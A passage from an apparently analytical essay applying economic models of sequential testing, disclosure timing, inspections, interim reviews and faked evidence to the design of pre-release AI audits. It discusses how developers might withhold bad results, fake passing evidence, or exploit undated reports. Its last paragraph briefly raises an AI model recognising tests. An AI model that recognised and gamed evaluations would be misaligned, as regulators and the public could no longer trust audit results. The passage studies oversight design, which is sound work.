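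$$\lambda\,\frac{p(1-p)}{|q-p|},$$

where $\lambda$ measures the speed of testing. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 per month. From a probability of safety of 0.6, news that raises it to 0.8 arrives at a rate of 1.2 per month, while conclusive proof of safety arrives at half that rate.

One way for the developer to test is to keep searching for conclusive proof of danger. If the model is dangerous, the proof takes a month to appear on average. As long as none appears, the odds of safety grow by a factor of $e$ each month, from 1.5 at the start. The table shows three possible stopping points, with a waiting cost of 0.1 a month for each side:

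| Probability of safety at which testing stops | Months of testing if no danger appears | Average months of testing | Chance of release | Regulator's payoff after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| 0.85 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 1.79 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

The regulator would wait for a test that ran to 0.85 or 0.90, but if it expects the developer to stop at 0.80, it refuses immediately. The developer then has only a moment to change the regulator's mind, so it looks for the quickest evidence that would be just enough for release. That evidence isn't worth waiting for, so the regulator was right to refuse. Che and colleagues prove that this complete failure is an equilibrium at any positive cost, however small.

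Testing can also succeed without a binding promise. Suppose the regulator expects testing to continue until the probability of safety reaches 0.90. If the developer pauses at 0.80 and asks for release, the regulator assumes the pause is temporary and waits. The developer gains nothing by stopping there, so it resumes testing, as the regulator expected. At a cost of 0.1 a month, stopping at 0.85, stopping at 0.90 and immediate refusal are all equilibria in this example.

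As the costs approach zero, the range of possible outcomes widens. Che and colleagues prove that equilibria can come arbitrarily close to the sender's best test, full revelation or anything in between. In the running example, the chance of release could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.75, and the regulator's payoff anywhere from 0 to 0.60. Immediate refusal also remains possible, so low costs don't guarantee that the regulator gets good evidence, or any evidence.

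But the developer's payoff can't fall gradually towards zero. If the regulator is willing to wait at all, the developer can run a fully revealing test, which takes two months on average. At 0.1 a month, that leaves the developer with at least 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. So in any equilibrium of the kind Che and colleagues study, where behaviour depends only on the current belief, the developer gets either nothing or at least 0.40.

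The sender's choice of test depends on how much convincing the receiver needs. If the receiver needs a probability below about 0.94 to act, the sender usually searches for bad news, though a sender with little to gain may gamble on finding good news when the receiver is very sceptical. If the receiver needs a higher probability, the sender still searches for bad news at some beliefs, but at others looks for one large piece of good news, and confidence falls while none arrives. Looking for good news seems less useful for AI, where proof of danger is much easier to imagine than proof of safety. A series of audits that each look for a different danger resembles the search for bad news, because every clean result raises confidence a little and one bad result can end the process.

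For AI, this model supports fixing the amount of testing more strongly than increasing the number of audits. A law that required a complete, specified audit before release would remove the developer's temptation to stop as soon as it had barely enough evidence. Even a published standard without legal force might help by leading both sides to expect testing to continue. Both suggestions apply the model to AI, and Che and colleagues don't test them.

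### Three ways to organise approval

Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements for dividing power between a drug company and a regulator. The company pays for research, and everyone sees the results. Each day's results move the probability that the drug is good up or down by a small random amount. The company gives up if this probability falls too low, and the regulator approves the drug if it rises high enough. The arrangements differ in who can demand more research and who can commit in advance.

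Under what Henry and Ottaviani call informer authority, the company may ask for approval only once, and the regulator must accept or reject the evidence as it stands. They associate this with the period after 1905, when the American Medical Association's council could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research. The company stops testing at the lowest probability the regulator will accept, 0.8 in the running example. As the losses from delay and the cost of research approach zero, the outcome approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

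Without commitment, the regulator can always ask for more evidence. It will do so at 0.8, because approval at that point is worth nothing and the company pays for the research. The company expects a longer and more expensive process, so it gives up sooner when results are bad. Henry and Ottaviani compare this with the rules after 1938.

If the regulator can commit, as they suggest it could after 1962, it announces a standard before research begins. As the first section explained, it chooses a more lenient standard than it otherwise would, so that the company persists longer after bad results. Lowering the standard slightly barely harms the regulator, because the old standard was the best one for a given point at which the company would give up. Both the regulator and the company are better off than without commitment.

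Their model can be applied to the running example if delay itself costs almost nothing. When the developer tests until the probability of safety reaches either a lower limit $s$ or an upper limit $S$, the chance of release is $(0.6-s)/(S-s)$. The expected cost of testing is

$$k\,\big(E[H(q_{\text{end}})]-H(0.6)\big),\qquad H(q)=(2q-1)\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $k$ is higher if testing is more expensive or its results are noisier. The developer chooses $s$ to maximise its chance of release minus this cost. With $k=0.1$ for cheap testing and $k=0.25$ for expensive testing, the results are:

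| Testing and regime | Developer gives up at | Regulator releases at | Chance of release | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff after testing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, one request for release | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Cheap, committed standard | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expensive, one request for release | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Expensive, committed standard | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

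Without commitment, the developer would not begin testing at either cost. A patient regulator would keep asking for more evidence until it was almost certain, and no developer starting from 0.6 would pay for that. The regulator's power to demand another audit at any time can therefore deter the developer from testing.

The regulator always prefers the committed standard to a single request. Commitment raises the combined payoff from 0.61 to 0.75 when testing is cheap, but lowers it from 0.48 to 0.45 when testing is expensive. Henry and Ottaviani prove more generally that informer authority gives the higher combined payoff once research is expensive enough, or at any research cost if both sides discount the future heavily enough.

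This ranking counts a company's gain from approval in full. For AI, a government might give the developer's profit less weight than harm to the public, which would favour the committed standard. But a strict release standard could leave some danger, because a developer that gives up on releasing a model may still use it internally.

A regulator could also keep the developer testing by paying for some of the tests. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a regulator that reimburses part of a company's trial costs if it approves the product. After each trial, the regulator either approves the product or asks for more evidence, and the company may quit.

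The regulator can limit the risk of a false approval across repeated trials by giving each trial a score that averages at most 1 if the product doesn't meet the required standard. It multiplies the scores and approves the product once the result reaches a level fixed in advance. If that level is 20, a substandard product has at most a 5% chance of ever being approved, no matter how many trials the company runs or when it stops.

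In simulations with public data on antibiotics, the scheme raised social utility by more than 35% compared with standard protocols that don't proceed in stages. Staging helps because a company is more willing to start a trial if it can stop paying when early results are poor. This is an advantage of several tests over one large test, but the simulations provide little evidence about its size for AI, where the costs and error rates are different.

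### Which regime AI release resembles

Where testing before release is voluntary, AI release is closest to informer authority, because the developer decides how much evidence to collect and when to put the model on the market. Outside evaluators can criticise the evidence or decline to endorse it, but they usually can't require another test. Customers then decide whether to adopt the model, as doctors once did with new drugs.

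Those customers may demand too little evidence, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people. Suppose customers lose only 1 from adopting a dangerous model, instead of the 4 that the regulator counts. They will adopt the model if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5. The prior probability is 0.6, so the developer can persuade them to adopt it without any testing.

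If a regulator gained the power to ask for more tests but could not bind itself to a standard, AI release would move towards the regime without commitment. Henry and Ottaviani assume that the developer must then either continue testing or give up. Che and colleagues point out that if the developer could also pause, and waiting made the regulator worse off, many outcomes would again be possible. An AI developer can easily pause external testing while it works on the model or uses it internally, so Che and colleagues' analysis seems the better guide to this regime.

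A law that specified the required evidence before training began would be closest to the committed regime. Regular audit dates alone would not be enough, because the developer would still not know what result it needed. The regulator would also need a way to bind itself to the standard, because it would be tempted to allow the release of a model that fell just short, as in the first section's example.

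## When the model changes between audits

Even a law that fixed the required evidence in advance would have to specify which version of the model the evidence must describe. Developers keep changing a model until they release it, so the version that passes an audit in the third month is not the one customers get in the ninth. If only the finished model can do harm, a final audit examines the right version, and earlier results are out of date by release. But an earlier version can also do harm if employees use it or someone steals it, and a final audit comes too late for that version.

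### How quickly a pass goes stale

Suppose the model in the running example can switch between safe and dangerous during development. More training might give it a dangerous ability, and safety work might remove a dangerous tendency. Each month a safe model has about a 4% chance of becoming dangerous, and a dangerous one has about a 6% chance of becoming safe. These rates are only illustrative. They keep the probability of safety at 0.6 as long as nobody audits the model. If an audit moves that probability to $q$, then $t$ months later it is

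$$0.6+(q-0.6)\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, use this kind of process to study when people disclose evidence about something that changes.

A pass in a perfect audit raises the probability to 1, and it then takes 6.9 months to fall to 0.8, the lowest the regulator will accept. A pass in the ordinary audit raises it only to 0.87, and it falls to 0.8 in three months.

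| Months from perfect audit to release decision | Probability of safety after a pass | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0 |

An old result can still help if the final audit is weak. The ordinary audit just before release is worth 0.22 alone, and a perfect audit three months earlier is worth 0.29. Together they are worth 0.43, because the regulator releases only models that pass both.

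The replacement proof still works here. At every stage, the regulator's probability that the finished model will be safe averages 0.6, so some single test of the finished model leads to the same decisions. Here, that test passes 81% of safe models and 3% of dangerous ones. The earlier condition that the model does not change is therefore stricter than necessary when there is only one decision, about the finished model, and the final auditor can run any test. If the final auditor can run only the ordinary audit, the early audit adds value.

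### Versions that do harm before release

Audit results are also less informative about earlier versions of the model. In the example, if a perfect final audit finds the finished model safe, there is still an 18% chance that the version from six months earlier was dangerous. A thief who copied that version may therefore have a dangerous model even though the released one is safe.

Saved checkpoints help only partly, because developers don't save every version. If a dangerous trait appears at a random time and lasts two weeks, monthly checkpoints will miss it about half the time. Testing a checkpoint also shows only how that version behaves in an audit, so the auditor needs usage logs to find out what it did inside the company. If a checkpoint is found to be dangerous after a copy has been stolen, the company can warn people but can't get the copy back.

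### How late a danger comes to light

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model testers trying to keep up with AI systems that keep getting more dangerous. They put danger on a single scale and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. The tester's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels the system hasn't reached always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

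If the true level is $y_t$, the estimate $\hat y$ is at or below some lower level $y$ only when every test between the two misses. Bova and colleagues show that this happens with probability

$$P(\hat y\le y)=\exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right),$$

where $r(u)$ is the detection rate at level $u$. If the rate is a constant $k$, the chance that a system has passed a threshold $y^*$ without detection is $e^{-k(y_t-y^*)}$. The estimate's average shortfall starts small, because the estimate can't go below zero, and approaches $1/k$ as danger grows.

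In their worked case, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by 1 per time step. They compare strong tests with weak ones that have a quarter of the detection rate. The figures they report imply rates of 2 and 0.5. They then consider what happens if testers have nothing good for levels above 6, where the rate drops to 0.1:

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected, in time steps |
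|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost 0 | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 0.1 | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.27 |

The average lag can mislead because it leaves out the crossings that testers never detect. This is why it is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the tests are worse. If the tests are strong only at levels below the threshold, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%.

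Bova and colleagues assume that a system which passes or fails a given test will do the same next time, so after each advance only the tests that have newly come within reach provide information. Testing at every step therefore has the same chance of missing the crossing altogether as testing once at the end, and its only advantage is an earlier warning.

Gaps between audits lengthen the lag. Once the tests can detect a danger, nobody finds out until the next audit, which is half an interval away on average. Auditing every four time steps therefore adds two steps to the lag. Auditing every two steps cuts that to one, which saves about as much time as replacing the weak tests with the strong ones.

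Testers with a limited budget must also decide which levels to test. Bova and colleagues find that testing only just above the current estimate lets the shortfall grow, because each underestimate leads testers to aim too low the next time. Testing only around the threshold doesn't show how fast danger is approaching it. They recommend splitting the budget between the two.

They also say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests can produce false alarms, and the chance of a miss may change as systems become more capable. They decline to estimate detection rates from published evaluations, so their lags are useful for comparing testing strategies but not as forecasts.

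### How fast models are changing

In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. At that rate of doubling, the horizon grows 1.2-fold between monthly audits, 1.8-fold between quarterly ones, 3.2-fold between half-yearly ones and tenfold between annual ones.

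This trend covers successive public models, not changes to one model during training. It is therefore more relevant to how often a regulator should audit a company's newest model than to how many audits a single model needs before release.

There is no good reason to think that one doubling of a model's time horizon equals one unit on Bova and colleagues' danger scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can score the results. Danger also depends on what a model tends to do, how well its safeguards work and who can use it. A model with twice the horizon of its predecessor could be safer if its developer had trained it better. If the two scales did match, the weak tests would detect a crossing about five and a half months late, and half-yearly audits would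 add another three months on average.

Equal growth in an AI system's time horizon doesn't mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that for these systems, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

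The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more than this uncertainty does. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

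Horizons on benchmarks may also be much longer than those on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The paper also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

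METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model's time horizon, and it may publish the result much later. At the November rate, the time horizon of the best public models grows by about 9% in two weeks.

### Dated and undated results

When an AI model changes, how much an audit result reveals about it depends on the result's age, and a developer that controls disclosure can exploit this. In Kolb and Zhou's model, a sender privately obtains one piece of evidence at a random time, which shows for certain whether the state was good or bad at that moment. The sender can't forge the evidence or commit to a disclosure plan, but may disclose the evidence whenever it likes, or never. It wants the receiver's belief in the good state to be as high as possible at every moment, and cares more about the near future than the distant future.

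If the evidence carries a verifiable date, the sender discloses good evidence at once, because delay wouldn't make it look any fresher and the receiver would have a lower opinion in the meantime. The sender holds bad evidence back until disclosing it would leave the receiver no more pessimistic than silence does. During the delay, the receiver becomes suspicious because no good news has arrived, and the bad evidence becomes less relevant because the state may have improved.

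At the rates given at the start of this section, and if evidence takes two months to arrive on average, a developer that got a bad result on the first day would hide it for about 5.4 months. By then, the developer's silence would have lowered the regulator's probability that the model is safe from 0.6 to about 0.25, which is the same probability that a bad result of that age implies.

An AI developer seeking release has even less reason to disclose a bad result. An old bad result can bring the probability back towards 0.6 but never above it, and the regulator requires 0.8. A developer that cares only about the release decision therefore gains nothing by disclosing a bad result, however old it is.

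If evidence is undated, the sender may delay good evidence too. When the receiver expects good evidence to come out immediately, a sender who waits a little can pass off old evidence as new. The sender accepts a lower belief from the receiver during the delay in return for a higher one afterwards. Kolb and Zhou show that some good evidence stays hidden for a time whenever the receiver's initial belief is high enough relative to the sender's impatience.

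The paper works out the details for a state that can't recover once it turns bad. The sender first stockpiles good evidence, then releases it at random times that don't depend on its age, and finally discloses any new good evidence at once. The sender never discloses bad evidence, whether or not it is dated, because it would always be damaging. Such a state resembles a dangerous ability that training can add but not remove.

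Leaving out dates doesn't prevent bad news from being delayed either. When the state can recover and the sender is impatient, Kolb and Zhou find an equilibrium in which the sender discloses good evidence immediately and bad evidence in occasional bursts. The gaps between bursts can be arbitrarily long.

The running example illustrates the harm from missing dates. In the ninth month, a developer shows the regulator an undated pass from a perfect audit. If the regulator thinks every age from zero to nine months is equally likely, it puts the probability of safety at 0.86 and releases the model. But if the pass is nine months old, the true probability is 0.76, and release has an expected value of −0.19. A developer with a fresh pass also loses credibility, because the regulator would have put the probability at 1 if the pass had been dated.

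Audit reports should therefore state when the auditor ran each test. Kolb and Zhou conclude that requiring dates can lead developers to disclose good evidence sooner and can prevent some of the longest delays in disclosing bad evidence. A developer could still withhold a bad result, but readers would later see from the date how long it had done so. A rule requiring auditors to publish every result within, say, two weeks would limit the delay directly.

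For an AI model, the version audited matters more than the date of the audit. In Kolb and Zhou's paper, the state changes at a constant rate, but an AI model can stay the same for two months and then change a lot in a few days of further training. If the audit report identifies the exact version, the regulator can see whether the developer has changed the model since the test. The regulator could check this easily with a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The report should also describe the software around the model. METR, for instance, tests models inside a scaffold that gives them tools and manages their steps, and the same weights may achieve more with a better scaffold.

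### When the developer is still learning

A developer's knowledge can also change while the model stays the same. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) models a seller who privately receives one signal per period about a product's fixed quality. The seller wants buyers to adopt the product as early as possible and must decide whether to persuade them now or wait until it knows more.

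In one example, the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers adopt it if the probability that it is good is at least 72%. The first signal is right 75% of the time and the second 80%. If the seller makes the best possible case after the first signal, the chance of adoption is 53%, and the seller can't use the second signal to persuade the remaining buyers. If the seller waits for both signals, the chance is 64%.

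The seller should therefore say nothing in the first period if adoption in the second is worth at least 95.5% as much as adoption in the first, and persuade buyers immediately if it is worth less than about 60% as much. Arieli and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently impatient seller does best to reveal everything it learns until buyers adopt, provided its belief moves up and down in equal steps. When a model has a fixed release date, an early decision has no extra value, so their example favours one late report over a series of early ones.

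But the seller in Arieli and colleagues' model can commit in advance to how it will report what it learns, which an AI developer may not be able to do. To reach the 64%, the seller must sometimes advise against adoption, although it always wants buyers to adopt. Without a binding promise, it would recommend the product whatever the signals were, and buyers would ignore the recommendation. If an outside auditor published both signals in full, buyers would adopt only after two good ones. That happens 32.5% of the time, which is worse for the seller but better for the buyers.

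## Whether expecting an audit changes what the developer does

In the examples so far, the model was safe with probability 0.6, or changed at fixed rates, whatever audits the developer expected. A real developer that expects an audit may do more safety work, or it may put its effort into looking safe. The regulator can't see which, a problem economists call moral hazard. The replacement theorem does not address this problem. A single final test can reveal everything a sequence of tests would have revealed and still give the developer weaker reasons to be careful than the sequence would.

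Punishing a developer only after harm occurs deters little if harm is rare. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a principal who pays an agent for a job that includes a costly safety step. The principal can't see whether the agent took the step, but a random inspection would reveal it. An agent that skipped the step loses its pay if an inspector finds out or if harm occurs. Suppose the pay is 100, the step costs 10, and skipping it causes harm 1% of the time. Without inspections, skipping the step saves the agent 10 and costs it only 1 in expected pay. An inspection probability of about 9% is enough to make the agent take the step.

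If the pay were 200, a probability of 4% would be enough, because the agent would have more to lose. Fallah and Jordan find that when the safety step becomes more expensive, the best contract pays the agent more and may involve fewer inspections. For an AI developer, the closest thing to this pay is the profit from release, which a regulator can withhold but can't easily increase. They also find that a principal with few inspectors may ignore the agents that are most expensive to inspect, which gives a company a reason to make itself hard to audit.

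### Two phases and one limited penalty

Fallah and Jordan's agent decides only once whether to take the safety step, but an AI developer makes such decisions over months. Suppose development has two phases, and skipping the safety work in either one saves the developer 10, after allowing for any effect on its chance of release. The regulator can make the developer lose at most 15 in total, perhaps because a larger fine would bankrupt it. An audit of a phase catches skipped work with probability 0.8, independently of what happens in the other phase.

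Under a final audit that examines both phases, a developer that skips the work in one phase saves 10 and expects to lose 0.8 × 15 = 12, so it would not skip just one. If it skips both, it saves 20, and the audit catches at least one lapse with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The expected penalty is 14.4, so the developer gains 5.6. The second lapse saves another 10 but adds only 2.4 to the expected penalty.

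If the regulator adds an interim audit of the first phase and ends the project if it finds skipped work, skipping each phase saves the developer 10 and loses it 12 on average. The developer can no longer save 20 before it loses 15.

| Schedule | Most profitable way to skip | Developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | Both phases | 20 |
| Final audit | Both phases | 5.6 |
| Final audit that catches every lapse | Both phases | 5 |
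| Interim and final audits, but the project always continues | The first phase, and the second too if the interim audit catches the first lapse | 6 |
| Interim and final audits, and the project ends after a lapse | One phase | −2 |

A more accurate final audit doesn't solve the problem, because the developer saves 20 and can lose only 15 even if detection is certain. An interim audit without the power to end the project doesn't help either, because once the developer has lost the full 15, it has nothing more to lose and skips the second phase as well.

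Whether the interim audit is needed depends on the size of the penalty. If the regulator could impose a penalty of about 20.8 or more, the final audit alone would deter skipping. With an interim audit that can end the project, a penalty of 12.5 is enough. Below 12.5, neither schedule deters skipping.

An interim audit can be valuable because it gets the developer to do the safety work, even if the regulator learns nothing from the result. When it succeeds, the developer does all the work and the audit finds nothing. The earlier sections would count this audit as worthless because they value audits only for what the regulator learns. Suppose the model has a 0.6 probability of being safe if the developer does the work in both phases and 0.3 if it does the work in neither, and the finished model is released only if it passes a perfect test. The interim audit then raises the regulator's expected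 payoff from 0.3 to 0.6.

False alarms weaken this effect. If each audit sometimes flags developers that did the work, doing the work protects the developer less. The risk of a false alarm in the second phase also makes the developer less worried about losing the project after the first. In this example, the developer starts to skip the first phase if the false alarm rate for each phase is above about 8%.

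The regulator also has to be willing to end the project. After finding a lapse, it might prefer to let the project continue once the developer has done the missing work. If doing that work is the only consequence, skipping it saves 10 and costs 8 on average, so the developer will skip it. The commitment problem that Khalil studied also arises here, because a regulator that expects a clean result has little reason to pay for the interim audit.

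### Using the rest of the project as a reward

A regulator can also reward good work at the halfway point. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines when this helps, using a model of an employer and an employee. The employee chooses whether to work before a review and again after it. Work raises average output by one unit per unit of time, but output also varies randomly. The employer sees total output only at the review and at the end, and can pay the employee anything from zero to a cap, $M$. The results depend only on the gap between the highest and lowest possible payments, so they also apply when the limit is on penalties.

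Without a review, the employer does best to set a bar for final output and pay the whole of $M$ if the employee clears it. If work costs the employee $c$ per unit of time, the employer can motivate work over a period of length $h$ only if

$$M\,\big[2\Phi(\sqrt{h}/2)-1\big]\ \ge\ c\,h,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term in square brackets is the most that working can add to the chance of clearing any bar.

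In the numerical example, the project lasts 1.5 units of time and $c$ is 0.6. Working throughout costs the employee 0.9 and raises the chance of clearing the best-placed bar by 46 percentage points, so the prize must be at least 1.96 to make working worthwhile. For a project half as long, the cost would be 0.45 and the increase 33 points, so a prize of 1.34 would be enough. The smaller prize is enough because halving the period halves the cost of working but reduces the increase in the chance of clearing the bar by only about a quarter.

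The employer can't pay the prize twice, so it rewards early work by changing the terms on which the employee continues. It already has to leave the employee some profit in the second phase to get them to work then. If doing well in the first phase earns the employee a larger share of that profit, the same money motivates work in both phases.

Cetemen and colleagues show that the best review needs at most four outcomes, which they call an incentive ladder. The table applies their formulas to the example, with a prize of 2 and the review at its best date, about 73% of the way through:

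| Review score | What happens next | Employee's expected gain after effort costs | Employer's expected payoff from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | The project ends without payment | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | Work continues, with a high bar for the prize | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Good | Work continues, with a low bar for the prize | 1.63 | −1.47 |
| Exceptional | The employee gets the prize at once and stops work | 2 | −2 |

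In the last step, the employer gives up the rest of the employee's work, because once the employee is sure of the largest possible payment, being excused from further work is the only reward left. Some projects need only the first two or three steps.

In this example, the review raises the employer's payoff for the whole project from 0.195 to 0.239. With a prize of 5 instead of 2, a review at any date lowers the payoff. Cetemen and colleagues prove that no review helps once the cap on the prize is high enough. The employer can then offer a very large prize for an outcome that an idle employee would almost never achieve, so it needs to leave the employee hardly any profit. A review would split the strong evidence from that final outcome into two weaker pieces.

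If the cap is just above the lowest level at which final evaluation can motivate work, a suitably timed review always helps. If the cap is slightly below that level, final evaluation can't motivate work, but a review can still get the employee to work in the first phase, and in the second phase if the project continues. The two-phase audit example has the same pattern, with penalties between 12.5 and 20.8.

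### Why a very early review does harm

An audit in the first month leaves plenty of future work to use as a reward, but there is little evidence to base that reward on. In *Midterm Review*, the difference between the average scores of a worker and a shirker grows in proportion to time, while the random variation grows only with the square root of time. Early scores are therefore almost all noise, and to motivate work the employer would have to attach very different consequences to high and low scores. Cetemen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently early review is worse than none.

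A late review is based on better evidence but can offer less, because little work remains. So when the cap is tight, a review very close to the end is also worse than a somewhat earlier one.

The result about early reviews holds when evidence builds up gradually through noisy scores. Cetemen and colleagues note that it can fail if even a short period can produce a rare but clear sign of work or shirking, although this doesn't by itself make an early review the best choice. An auditor might get clear evidence in the first month by checking whether the developer ran a required test, but probably not by trying to infer the developer's effort from a model's early safety scores.

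Cetemen and colleagues consider only one review, so their results don't show that more reviews would help further. They also assume that past work doesn't affect how hard or productive later work is, but in AI development it may have a large effect. A developer that neglects safety early might have to retrain the model later, and an early audit could help it avoid this, as discussed in the earlier section on interim decisions.

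### The promises behind the ladder

In Cetemen and colleagues' model, the employer commits to the whole plan at the start, and the table shows why it has to. By the time of the review, the employer can no longer influence the first phase. The high bar is then worth 0.04 to the employer and every other step is worth zero or less, so an employer free to choose would set the high bar for everyone, whatever their score. The employee would foresee this and would not work in the first phase.

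A regulator using the ladder would have to promise a developer an easier final standard in return for a good interim result, and then keep that promise. The top step would be especially hard to defend, because the regulator would approve the AI model early and excuse the developer from further safety work. In the theoretical model, the employer loses only output when the employee stops, but unfinished safety work could harm the public. Exempting AI models from the final audit also lets a developer exploit the interim one, as in Su and colleagues' trials. The lower half of the ladder seems more suitable for AI. A poor result would end the project, and any other result would lead to the same strict final audit. But this half alone gives the developer less reason to do well than the full ladder would.

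### When the developer can fake the evidence

So far, we have assumed that an audit either catches skipped work or misses it, but a developer might also pay to make a bad record look good. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study this problem for a principal who tests an agent but can't commit to future tests. They mention a regulator's audits as an application. The agent knows whether it is a good or a bad type. At each moment, the principal accepts the agent, rejects it or pays to keep testing.

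Applied to AI, the agent is a developer that knows whether its model is safe, which a real developer may not. The regulator can look for conclusive evidence of safety, which leads to release, or of danger, which leads to refusal. A developer with a dangerous model can pay to make it look exactly like a safe one for as long as it keeps paying. Tests reveal nothing during that time, so the regulator has to keep them mild enough that faking isn't worth its cost:

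$$\lambda_{\text{pass}}\,(H-V)+\lambda_{\text{fail}}\,(V-F)\ \le\ c.$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{pass}}$ is the monthly rate at which a model that looks safe would pass, and $\lambda_{\text{fail}}$ is the monthly rate at which an undisguised dangerous model would fail. The developer gets $H$ from release and $F$ from refusal. If it has a dangerous model and doesn't fake, it currently expects $V$. Faking costs $c$ a month. The first term is the developer's gain from a chance of passing, and the second is its gain from avoiding failure. Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget.

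Suppose release is worth 1 to the developer, refusal is worth −1, and faking lowers its payoff by 1.6 a month. If a developer with a dangerous model is pessimistic and expects −0.8, the regulator can look for danger at a rate of up to 8 a month without giving it a reason to fake, because failing would leave it only slightly worse off than it expects. The regulator can look for proof of safety at a rate of only 0.9. If the developer expects −0.1, the limits are 1.8 for danger and 1.5 for proof of safety. The regulator must therefore look for danger much less intensively as this developer becomes more hopeful.

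The regulator usually spends its whole budget on one kind of test. Its benefit and its use of the budget are both proportional to the rates of the two tests, so it chooses whichever test gives more benefit for the same use of the budget. In the equilibria that Cetemen and Dilmé study, it looks only for danger or only for safety, with tests that become less intense, until it reaches a belief at which it looks for both equally and its belief stops changing.

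In these equilibria, the regulator never releases a model just because a long search for danger has found nothing. If the regulator were close to releasing it, a developer with a dangerous model would have a lot to lose from failing, so the regulator could search for danger only weakly and would do better to look for proof of safety. In Che and colleagues' model, by contrast, clean results can build confidence until the receiver acts. Clean results are a poor basis for release here because the developer can fake them.

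In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, testing always leads to the right decision once it begins, but one type of developer waits longer for that decision. A search for danger identifies dangerous AI models sooner and keeps developers of safe ones waiting, while a search for safety does the reverse.

If faking costs the developer too little, the regulator doesn't test. In the running example, suppose release is worth 1 more to the developer than refusal, and testing costs the regulator 0.1 a month. By Cetemen and Dilmé's formula, testing is worthwhile only if faking costs more than 0.125 a month. If faking costs less, the regulator decides immediately, and it refuses release when the probability of safety is 0.6.

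The limit on intensity is a reason to spread tests over time. If faking costs 0.2 a month, a regulator that looks equally hard for both kinds of evidence can expect a conclusive result after five months. A final week of testing at the same intensity has less than a 5% chance of producing one. A regulator that packed all the testing into that week would make faking worthwhile and learn nothing. But this argument holds only if the developer has to keep paying for as long as it fakes. If it could fake any number of tests for a single payment, spreading them out would lose this advantage. If each test cost a lot to fake, a short series of different tests could work well.

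### What commitment to later tests would change

Cetemen and Dilmé also work out what the regulator would do if it could commit to a whole testing plan. If it starts testing, it keeps the tests the same until one gives a conclusive result. Under one such plan, the regulator searches for danger as hard as possible, and for proof of safety as hard as it can without making faking worthwhile. It withholds release until it finds that proof, even when, after months without a failure, the model is almost certainly safe.

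A developer gains little from gaming an early test if the regulator has promised equally hard tests later. Without that promise, the regulator would eventually want to stop testing and release the model. The developer would then have more to gain from faking results until testing stopped, and the regulator would have to make its tests milder to discourage this.

The regulator could also commit to looking only for proof of safety and never formally refusing a model. A developer with a dangerous model would then wait forever. The regulator would find it hard to stick to this plan, because it would keep paying for tests while becoming increasingly certain that the model is dangerous.

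In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, even the regulator without commitment must release an AI model after a pass and refuse it after a fail. They report that some of their equilibria survive if the regulator can ignore the results, but that in other cases it may have to choose tests at random and the developer may fake part of the time. A law could set these consequences for a formal result and still leave the regulator free to choose the tests.

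*Midterm Review* supports an interim audit because the regulator can promise how it will use the result. *Dynamic Test Design* supports repeated testing because a regulator that can't make promises has to test gently. The second argument fits a discretionary regulator better, but only if the developer knows what it needs to hide. The theory doesn't cover an AI model that recognises tests without the developer's help.

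### Announced dates or surprise audits

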